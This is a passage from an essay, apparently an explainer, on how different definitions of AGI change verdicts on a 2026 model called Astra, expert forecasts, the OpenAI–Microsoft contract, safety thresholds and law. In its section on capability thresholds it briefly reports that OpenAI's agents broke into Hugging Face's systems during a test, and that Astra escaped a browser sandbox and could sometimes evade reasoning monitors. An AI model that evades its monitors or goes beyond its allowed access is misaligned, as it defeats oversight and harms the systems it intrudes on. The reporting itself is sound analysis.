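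The gap between 12 hours and 70 minutes matters to anyone who wants a reliable worker. On a curve of METR's kind that passes through both points, the odds of success shrink by about a third each time the task doubles in length. At a 99 percent success rate, the curve gives a task length of only about 20 seconds. That estimate is unreliable because a handful of faulty tasks could distort this end of the curve, which is one reason METR doesn't publish a 99 percent figure. But the 12-hour figure would badly mislead someone who asks about AGI because they want to know whether they can leave a system to do a task unsupervised.

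Later measurements look better. On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models including Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The jump from 12 hours is probably due in part to changes in the test, since METR had added much longer tasks and had said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its older set. No model matched people on open-ended work that calls for judgment.

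### The verdict under each definition

The AGI Society found no generally accepted test for AGI. Several of the tests researchers have proposed require a body. In the one named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, for example, a machine must walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. For Turing's test, the Society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. The table applies the main definitions to what testers have published about Astra.

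| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: wide range, flaws allowed | Yes | Chatbots already qualified in 2023 |
| Chen's group: almost all cognitive tasks a human can do | Yes, by their reasoning | They thought weaker models qualified in February |
| Morris and colleagues: median skilled adult on most tasks | Untested | Nobody seems to have run a broad enough set of tasks with human comparisons |
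| Hendrycks and colleagues: well-educated adult in ten domains | Untested, probably no | Long-term memory is doubtful |
| ARC Prize: learns any skill as efficiently as a human | Not shown | Passed one kind of game, and only with OpenAI's own features |
| Legg and Hutter: reward across all computable environments | Impossible to test exactly | Nobody can calculate the score |
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms humans at most valuable work | Untested | No human comparison across a wide range of jobs |
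| Quattrociocchi and colleagues: dependable in unfamiliar situations | Probably no | Still unreliable at long tasks |
| Recursive AI: does all AI research without people | No | People ran Astra's training, though other models helped to supervise it |

Memory is the doubtful point in the fourth row because GPT-5 scored zero for storing new information. Astra can keep notes when it runs out of room and search its earlier work, and Brockman told Stratechery that writing things down this way had taken models further than seemed reasonable. He considers it a detail whether memory belongs inside the model. Hendrycks and colleagues say such aids hide the weakness. The two sides would disagree about how to describe a person with amnesia who can hold down some jobs by keeping a very good diary.

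Astra's release does not clearly change any of these verdicts from no to yes. Earlier models already met the definitions that Astra meets, and the others are either still unmet or lack the evidence for a verdict. That supports the critics' suspicion that the announcement was timed to the launch more than to any measurement. Brockman partly conceded this when he allowed that AGI might have arrived with the previous model or might arrive with the next.

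People outside the companies also adjust the standard. Musser says the leading laboratories now try to erase the boundary between people and machines that the AI effect kept in place, while Forrester, a business consultancy, accuses Marcus of raising the standard. Marcus helped to develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, then answered Huang with a list of ten tasks that he uses for a bet. One of them is writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult could do. Forrester has a point, since a listener can't tell whether a "no" means that Astra is below an ordinary person or below a prize-winning writer.

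### Objections to the word itself

Some critics would refuse the word even if Astra scored full marks in every row. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that there is no agreed definition of AGI, or even of intelligence, so a company can announce that AGI is close, or here, without anyone being able to prove it wrong. The promise of what AGI will do then serves to excuse what is happening now, such as heavy spending on data centres and the replacement of workers by systems that do the job worse. They would have people ignore the label and ask what each product does, to whom, and at whose expense.

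The AI Now Institute argues that if AGI will eventually cure diseases and solve climate change, building it seems more urgent than any other way of pursuing those aims. Objections to its energy use, its lack of profit or the power of a few companies then look petty. Because the benefit is always in the future, the companies never have to show that they have delivered it. On this account, the vagueness of the term is useful to the companies, and a precise definition would weaken their case for building AGI.

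Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, address researchers instead of the public. They think that sharing an undefined goal creates an illusion of agreement, encourages bad science because vague hypotheses are hard to test, and disguises political choices about what machines should do as technical ones. The word "general" also lets researchers put off deciding which tasks matter and for whom. They recommend pursuing several specific, competing goals at once and giving a larger say to other disciplines and the people the technology affects.

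One reply is that an idea isn't empty just because people use it vaguely or out of self-interest. "Healthy" is vague, and cereal companies have abused it for decades, yet some diets are healthier than others. A drug company profits from claiming that its drug works, but the drug may still work. We demand a trial with a stated outcome to test such a claim, and anyone who doubts Huang can demand the same. The term also didn't begin as a sales pitch for trillion-dollar companies, even if Goertzel hoped it would bring in money for his own projects.

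The reply works well against the claim that AGI means nothing. Each definition in the table has a meaning, and with enough effort testers could settle whether a system meets several of them. The reply works less well for the bare statement "AGI has arrived." People can argue over whether a man with thin hair is bald, but everyone agrees about the clear cases at either end. With AGI, informed people looking at the same scores disagree about whether Astra is a clear case. Nobody can check the statement until the speaker says which definition applies, so Marcus was right to ask for one.

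This argument does little to answer Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who can accept that AGI means something and still think it a poor goal. A better reply is that aiming at generality has worked. Developers who trained models on a huge range of text got systems that write programs, prove theorems and hold conversations, which decades of specialised research had not produced. But many of those results would have followed from the narrower aim of building better language models, and nobody can test how much the word AGI contributed.

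### Whether the public shares these reasons

The academics, analysts and journalists quoted in September know the term, follow the companies and have opinions about stock market flotations. Most people don't know what AGI stands for, and those who have never heard the term can't have rejected it because OpenAI uses it.

General distrust of AI companies might still influence people's answers even when an interviewer explains the term AGI, but existing surveys can't isolate that effect. Quinnipiac found that few Americans trust AI-generated information most of the time, but because the question was about information, a doubtful answer could reflect concern about errors, distrust of the company, or both. Distrust doesn't keep people from using ChatGPT. Brockman told Stratechery that it has a billion users and that perhaps a third of Americans use it every week.

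A survey that Halperin helped to run, covering groups from ordinary people to AI researchers, is a little more relevant. Most respondents expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. Company leaders talk about growth of 5 or 10 percent, so the public evidently doesn't accept their forecasts in full. But AI researchers, who can judge the technology for themselves, also gave modest answers. The survey was also about growth, and someone could accept that AGI had arrived while expecting companies to take years to use it.

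An experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would show people a short, accurate description of what a system can do and how often it fails, followed by the sentence "This is artificial general intelligence." They would tell some participants that the sentence came from the company that sells the system, tell others that it came from a university tester with no stake in it, and give the rest no source. They would also vary the failure rate. If distrust explains the resistance, changing the speaker should change how many people agree, and the failure rate should make little difference. If premise 4 is right, the failure rate should change how many people agree, and the speaker should make little difference. People who share Bender and Hanna's objection would reject the sentence in every version.

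A cheaper check would be to repeat an old poll question. In 2023, 28 percent of Americans told Public First that a human-level AGI already existed, when no chatbot could do what Astra does and most of the company announcements had not yet been made. If fewer people said so today, after three years of better models and more forceful claims, the models' errors could hardly be the reason, and distrust of the people making the claims would become a much more likely one.

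## How the choice of definition changes forecasts

Someone who says AGI is twenty years away may expect AI to improve slowly, or may expect rapid progress but require a lot of a machine before calling it AGI. The date alone doesn't show which. The term AGI could lead people to give late dates by making them picture a flawless machine, but AI researchers, who don't learn about the technology from films, also give dates decades apart when a questionnaire describes the target differently.

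### Every task or every occupation

In the autumn of 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes two of the survey's questions about when machines would outperform people at everything. One, which 1,714 people answered, concerned "high-level machine intelligence", defined as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The other, which 774 people answered, concerned "full automation of labor", defined as existing when developers could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents were asked to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, not what employers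 would adopt.

The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), on the first survey in the series, also reported a gap, with the automation of all occupations 122 years away.

| Survey | 50% chance, every task | 50% chance, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
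| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The order of the dates is odd, because an occupation is made up of tasks. A machine that can do everything a nurse does can do a nurse's job, so once machines can do every task, there should be no occupation they can't do.

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know its cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so anyone who expected a disaster might have given a later date for occupations. It is hard to believe that this explains a 69-year gap. The question about occupations also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made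 the automation of all occupations seem further off.

Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", though their other answers are evidence against this. The jobs they most often named as the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics (91 answers) and science (77), followed by healthcare (56) and management (49). Most of these are desk jobs, and many resemble the respondents' own.

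The remaining suggestion is that respondents ignored the instruction to consider only feasibility. This seems plausible, because an occupation brings to mind employers, licences and customers in a way that a task doesn't. If so, many experts forecast what people will let a machine do rather than what it can do.

Smaller changes in wording also moved the dates. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a milestone, and the other half gave the chance of reaching it within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The forecast for a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 with the second. That difference is only a quarter of the one between the forecasts for tasks and occupations.

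The method of combining the answers also affects the forecast. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement. Suppose one person is nearly certain of 2030, another of 2040 and a third of 2200. The average of their dates is 2090, but the average of their curves passes 50 percent in 2040.

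A precise target makes it possible to see when a forecast is wrong. The researchers also gave dates for 39 specific tasks. They expected solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, to take the longest, at 27 years, or until about 2050. AI proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

### Expert forecasts in 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the pair of questions since 2023, so it isn't known whether researchers still forecast such a long gap between tasks and occupations. The newest comparable source is a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The definition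 allowed the system to cost up to five times as much to run as human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, forecast 2047.

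The 2050 date applies only to futures in which AGI arrives this century. If the chance of that is 80 percent, the overall chance of AGI reaches 50 percent when 62.5 percent of those futures have it (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers, but a headline that gives 2050 without the condition is about seven years too early.

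This target is easier than "every task, better and more cheaply" because it leaves out physical work, and a system could meet it while failing a tenth of tasks and costing a lot. Yet the date is slightly later than the earlier survey's 2047, despite nearly three years of fast progress in between. The higher bar of the 90th percentile, the different group of experts and the need for a majority of them to agree may each explain some of this.

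The same experts also expected AI to reach 80 percent success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, twenty years before their date for AGI. A journalist could fairly report either date as the experts' forecast of when AI will catch up with people. The institute's post also describes its target as the 90th percentile in the main text, but as "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks" in a footnote. A reader who sees only the footnote will think the experts were predicting something considerably harder.

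### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts, has separate questions on "weakly general" and "general" AI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system that can pass a fairly easy Turing test, work out what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences, and score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The system must also learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play.

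Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* sets harder conditions, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces in full:

- passing a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions and try to expose the machine
- assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 car, or something equivalent, with suitable robot hands and written instructions
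- scoring at least 75 percent in every subject, and 90 percent on average, on a large set of exam questions by Dan Hendrycks and others
- solving 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer

One system has to do all of this, and it must be unified enough to explain its answers or report on its progress with the car. The forecasters' median dates have moved a good deal:

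| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| Summer or autumn 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |
| After 10 November 2026 | no figure | April 2030 | |

On a third Metaculus question, forecasters estimate how many months will pass between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligence. In summer or autumn 2026 the median answer was 28. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the date for general AI. Medians from different questions don't add up exactly, and far fewer people answered the third one. But the order makes sense because the general AI question requires a robot to assemble a model car, and a machine might far surpass people at mental work before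 a robot can fit tiny parts together. Morris and colleagues leave physical skill out of their definition, so they could call such a machine AGI before it met Metaculus's criteria for general AI.

Critics have also called the same criteria too weak. The person who set up Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worries that a rigid system could pass without being able to develop new abilities. Traders on that site put the chance that this objection will prove right at 76 percent, though very few took part. Both complaints can be correct, because the criteria demand a manual skill that many definitions ignore but don't test the ability to keep learning, which Chollet treats as central.

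Metaculus would also accept a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the conditions. Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" doesn't qualify, because it mentions none of those conditions.

### Doubts about scaling

A March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) included a survey in which 76 percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67 percent were academics and 19 percent were from companies (van der Weij, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*).

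People often cite the result as evidence that AGI is far off, but whether it supports that depends on what the respondents took AGI to mean. TechSpot defined AGI as systems that "match or surpass human cognition". Matching and surpassing are quite different targets, and the wording is the magazine's, so we can't infer from it what the researchers had in mind.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought AGI had arrived in 2023. Anyone who shared their definition would hardly say that current approaches were unlikely to produce it, so most respondents must have meant something more capable than the chatbots of early 2025. They might have meant a machine that learns as efficiently as a person, one that remembers what happened last week, or one that outperforms every expert, and the 76 percent may well include people who had each of these in mind.

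"Scaling" is just as unclear. A researcher who believes that AGI needs long-term memory, and that no amount of extra computing power will supply it, belongs in the 76 percent even if they expect engineers to add a good memory within two years. The finding is about one route to AGI, so it doesn't conflict with forecasts that AGI will arrive soon.

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they bet on. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. They agree that doing eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

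| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Human experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

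A reader of the announcement objected that books, screenplays and discoveries of that quality verge on "super" intelligence. The scoring supports this objection, because Brundage can't win unless AI manages at least one of those three tasks. A system that did only the other seven would follow films, learn games, practise law and write software. Marcus would still win, but his victory would not show that AGI, in the modest sense, had failed to arrive.

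*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* objects more generally that "anything a human can do" is a higher standard than it sounds, because people vary so much that meeting it would require the abilities of many different geniuses at once. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd argues against simply lowering the standard to the average person, because employers hire people who specialise in the work. Morris and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing a machine with a typical specialist in each field.

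The reader also assumed that what is hardest for people will be hardest for machines. By late 2026 that looked doubtful. Before any model can reliably follow a new film, the judges might have to decide whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery and whether people contributed too much to it.

The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage defines its target more carefully than most forecasts do. A panel of judges will decide whether tasks are feasible with modest resources, for example a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The terms exclude physical tasks and rule out using ten completely separate systems. Because the target is fixed, the remaining disagreement is about progress. At odds of ten to one, Brundage's side is a good bet only if his chance of winning is above 91 percent (20 ÷ 22). In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus'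 *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17 percent. Forecasts for the easier tasks were more optimistic, with the site showing a 99 percent chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030.

### One set of beliefs and three dates

In an invented example, Ana divides work into five kinds and writes down when she expects machines to reach two levels in each. This example separates the effect of the definition from the effect of beliefs about progress.

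| Kind of work | As good as a typical professional | Better than the best professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming | 2025 | 2027 |
| Office work across several programs | 2028 | 2031 |
| Projects that last for months | 2031 | 2036 |
| Teaching and managing people | 2035 | 2044 |
| Physical work in unfamiliar places | 2041 | 2055 |

Three pollsters now ask her when AGI will arrive, each with a different definition:

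- **As good as a typical professional at most kinds of work.** She needs three of the five, and the third arrives in **2031**.
- **As good as a typical professional at every kind of work.** She has to wait for physical work, in **2041**.
- **Better than the best professionals at all mental work.** She ignores the last row and reads down the right-hand column to **2044**.

If three pollsters each define AGI differently and ask Ana whether it will exist by 2035, she says yes to one and no to the other two, without having changed her mind about anything.

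Ana's friend Ben expects every future step four years sooner than she does. But he forecasts AGI for 2040 because he uses the third definition, while Ana uses the first and forecasts it for 2031. Anyone who compares only the dates will wrongly conclude that Ben is more sceptical than Ana.

Requiring every ability pushes the forecast for AGI even later once we allow for uncertainty. Suppose four abilities each have a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2035. If they are independent, the chance that all four arrive by then is about 6 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Progress in one area usually helps the others, so the real chance would be higher, but it can't exceed 50 percent.

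### Approaching a vague border

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving suggests that these differences matter little until AGI is close. He compares progress towards AGI to a drive towards a region with vague borders. The driver doesn't need to know exactly where the region begins until they get there.

Ana's dates show that the choice of definition makes a larger relative difference as the dates get closer. In 1976, the dates for her earliest and latest definitions of AGI were 55 and 68 years away, so the choice changed the wait by about a quarter. In 2026 they are 5 and 18 years away, so the later date is more than three times as far off.

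Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, similarly calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term worked well in the early 2000s, when every system was plainly narrow, but today's best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. She adds that if AI had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because its abilities are so uneven, it may meet them years apart.

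A system could qualify as recursive AI and never meet the broader definitions. Irving's comparison fails here because a car that keeps going will eventually cross every border.

*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* treats disputes over AGI as a sign that it is close. One reply points out that people also disagree about what the second coming will look like, and it is right that disagreement about an idea proves nothing. But disagreement about whether a particular machine qualifies as AGI, among people who know what it can do, is better evidence. Nobody had that argument about Deep Blue. Even so, it shows only that we are close to meeting the loosest definition of AGI, and a machine that meets the strictest may be decades away.

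Toner advises naming the milestone that matters, such as AI that does all AI research by itself or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. She still finds "superintelligence" useful for anything far beyond today's systems because it is a long way off. President Trump's renaming order will make that harder.

### What a forecast question has to state

Most of the confusion comes from what forecasting questions leave out. A usable question has to state which tasks count, whom the machine must match, how often it must succeed, how much it may cost, and whether being able to do the work is enough or people must also be using it.

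| Question | Tasks | Comparison group | Reliability | Cost | Ability or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | Every task | Human workers | Not stated | Less than people | Ability |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Every occupation | Human workers | Not stated | Less than people | Ability |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of tasks in each non-physical job | 90th-percentile professional | Not stated | Up to five times human labour | A product on sale |
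| Metaculus, general AI | Four tests, one with a robot | Fixed scores and human judges | Unclear | Not stated | Ability |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten | From ordinary adults to prize-winners | Required for some tasks | About $1 million and ten person-weeks per task | Ability |

The definitions are weakest on reliability. The Metaculus criteria on Manifold require a system that can "reliably" pass the Turing test, but one demonstration is enough. A model with a one-in-five chance of passing could meet that condition through repeated attempts. Even rare errors can ruin a long job, so leaving out reliability could shift the forecast date by years.

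A question with all five parts might read: "By the end of 2035, will an AI system be able to complete at least 95 percent of 1,000 randomly chosen week-long office jobs, on its first attempt and without help, at least as well as the median professional in the relevant occupation and for no more than that person's wage? Success in a controlled test counts, even if no employer uses the system."

Asking when AI will be able to do a given set of jobs is clumsy, because somebody still has to choose the jobs and grade the work. The question also doesn't cover plumbing or friendship. Making a definition more precise always narrows it. Metaculus's question on general AI, for example, required a machine to assemble a model Ferrari. Several narrow questions cover more than one does, and people can use the forecast that bears on their own decision. A student deciding whether to train as a radiologist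 needs to know when hospitals will hand over the work to AI, which depends on the law and on patients as well as on the software. Somebody who fears criminal misuse needs to know when AI will first be able to help criminals, which may be many years earlier.

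## How the choice of definition changes safety policy, contracts and law

Between 2019 and 2026, the definition of AGI could have moved billions of dollars, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its main backer, gave the two companies different rights before and after AGI arrived.

### The clause in the Microsoft contract

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from then on. Under the clause, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI reached AGI. Such a clause works only if someone can tell when AGI has arrived, but the definition in OpenAI's Charter includes no list of jobs and no test.

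The companies seem to have found a substitute. Willison quotes a summary of a December 2024 report by The Information, based on documents that OpenAI gave to investors. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it also depends on competition. Suppose two companies released equally good systems that could do any office job. Competition would push the price down towards the cost of running them, so neither company would make much money and neither would pass the profit test. A company with a mediocre product and no rivals could pass. The reported test is also whether the systems *could* generate the profits, so somebody would still have to judge that before the money came in.

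Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could declare that AGI had been reached, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early. Fortune gives OpenAI's public definition as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a person or better. OpenAI's Charter requires the system to *outperform* people and doesn't limit the work to cognitive tasks, so physical labour counts too. In a contract, these differences could have decided who had rights to the technology.

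On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said jointly that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. Neither announcement gave the definition. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) published new terms that leave out AGI.

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
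|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 if that is sooner | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |
| Selling other developers access to the models | Only through Microsoft's cloud service until AGI | Through any cloud service |

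Under the October terms, OpenAI had a financial reason to want an earlier verdict that AGI had been reached, and Microsoft had a reason to want a later one. If OpenAI owed Microsoft a hypothetical $10 billion a year, a verdict one year earlier would have saved OpenAI $10 billion. The April terms removed this incentive by making the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison interprets this phrase to mean that the AGI clause is dead, and Brockman's remark in September that the term no longer triggered anything in the contract supports his interpretation.

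OpenAI said the change was meant to make the partnership simpler and more predictable. The two companies had tried defining AGI by a profit figure and then leaving the decision to a panel before they settled on fixed dates. The public's image of AGI played no part in this, since the companies were free to define the term as they liked.

The change also affects how to read the announcements of September 2026. Five months earlier, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel and could have cost Microsoft its share of the revenue. By September, Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without any contractual effect. The announcement is less informative because it had no such consequences, although OpenAI also had one less motive to make a false one.

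### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains a second commitment that depends on what counts as AGI. OpenAI feared that late-stage AGI development would become a race without enough time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

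To apply this promise, somebody has to define success, estimate another company's chance of achieving it, and decide whether that company is safe enough to deserve help. Whether the promise applies depends on the definition. On Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view, AGI arrived by 2023, so the race is over and the promise has no further effect. On a definition that includes a robot assembling a model car, the two-year window may not have started yet.

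Under the Charter's own definition, Anthropic may be close enough to AGI to meet one of the Charter's conditions. In July 2026 Altman described AGI as very close. Two months later, Anthropic's best public model was only two points behind Astra on Epoch AI's index. If OpenAI thought its own chance of reaching AGI within two years was better than even, it could hardly put Anthropic's much lower. The remaining conditions are that the rival gets there first and is safety-conscious. OpenAI could dispute both, and the Charter gives outsiders no way to settle the matter.

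Altman (2026) published a new set of commitments, *Our principles*, on 26 April, the day before the new Microsoft terms. He undertakes to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he doesn't mention the old promise or explain its absence. Euronews (2026) reported the omission under a heading that said OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

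Collaborating is a much weaker commitment than ceasing to compete, and it has no trigger. A defender could reply that the old trigger never worked, because a company can always say that its rival's chance is 45 percent. That is a fair criticism of the wording, but it was also a reason to write a better trigger, based on something testers can measure.

### Capability thresholds

AI companies already write triggers of that kind for other purposes. A capability threshold is a stated dangerous ability that sets off safety measures, whether or not anyone considers the system AGI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. It addresses severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

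| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert create a dangerous new threat, or does all the laboratory work without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
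| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model at the High level needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model at the Critical level needs them during development too, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards meeting a Critical standard. None of the six thresholds uses the term AGI. The last threshold comes close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call recursive AI, but it describes an effect that a company can look for in its own laboratory.

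In August 2026, after a few days of testing Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, moved testing into isolated environments, and began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions.

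OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that in further testing Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark that asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers. During that test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took control of the underlying computer. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first model to receive that rating.

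OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. When the model came out on 3 September, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Brockman spoke of the AGI era the same day, but the announcement did not affect what OpenAI trained or who could use the result, both of which the cyber rating had already changed.

A second cause, unrelated to thresholds, contributed to the delays. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI afterwards paused some of its largest training runs for two weeks, including some for Astra.

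Errors matter much less for a dangerous ability than for a useful one. An office worker who produces a correct report one time in five is no use to an employer. But if a model can break into a system one time in five, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and can usually see which attempt worked. AI should therefore be taken seriously even while it still makes mistakes. Astra still fails at much ordinary office work, yet OpenAI thought it too dangerous to release without new protections.

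Thresholds remove the argument over AGI, but they still require a good deal of judgement. People can dispute how many systems are "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one has to be. OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and decided that its safeguards were sufficient. In August it paused only part of its work on Astra, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that honoured the 2025 wording. One of the safeguards was monitoring Astra's written reasoning, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what appears there, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to try.

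Still, a company can act more easily on "we cannot rule out the Critical level" than on "we cannot rule out AGI," which would have been true of every leading model since 2023 under at least one definition.

### General-purpose models and the law

Laws have to define their terms. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that shows "significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into other developers' products. Companies that sell such models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. They have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations.

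The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model requires breadth and a modest level of ability, with no comparison to people. Lawmakers plainly meant it to cover ChatGPT and its rivals. European law therefore treats general AI as something already on sale, and the term "general-purpose AI" has provoked none of the argument that "AGI" does. The word "general-purpose" may help, because it makes people think of a tool. The lack of argument is weak evidence about the public, though, since few people outside companies and law firms have reason to read the definition.

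Several members of the U.S. Congress have tried to define AGI and similar terms. In a July 2025 bill (U.S. Senate, 2025), Senator Mike Rounds proposed an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon and defined AGI as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow AI. This definition is close to the modest meaning of AGI, and the word "potential" loosens it further.

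Congress approved a similar committee in the annual defence act in December 2025, by then renamed the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), mentions AGI four times and never defines it. The committee's first duty is to prepare for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that approach or achieve AGI. It can manage without a definition because it only studies the subject and reports by January 2027, so nobody gains or loses a right when it decides that something falls outside its remit.

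Two months after Rounds, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which defines "artificial superintelligence". To qualify, an AI would need to do three things:

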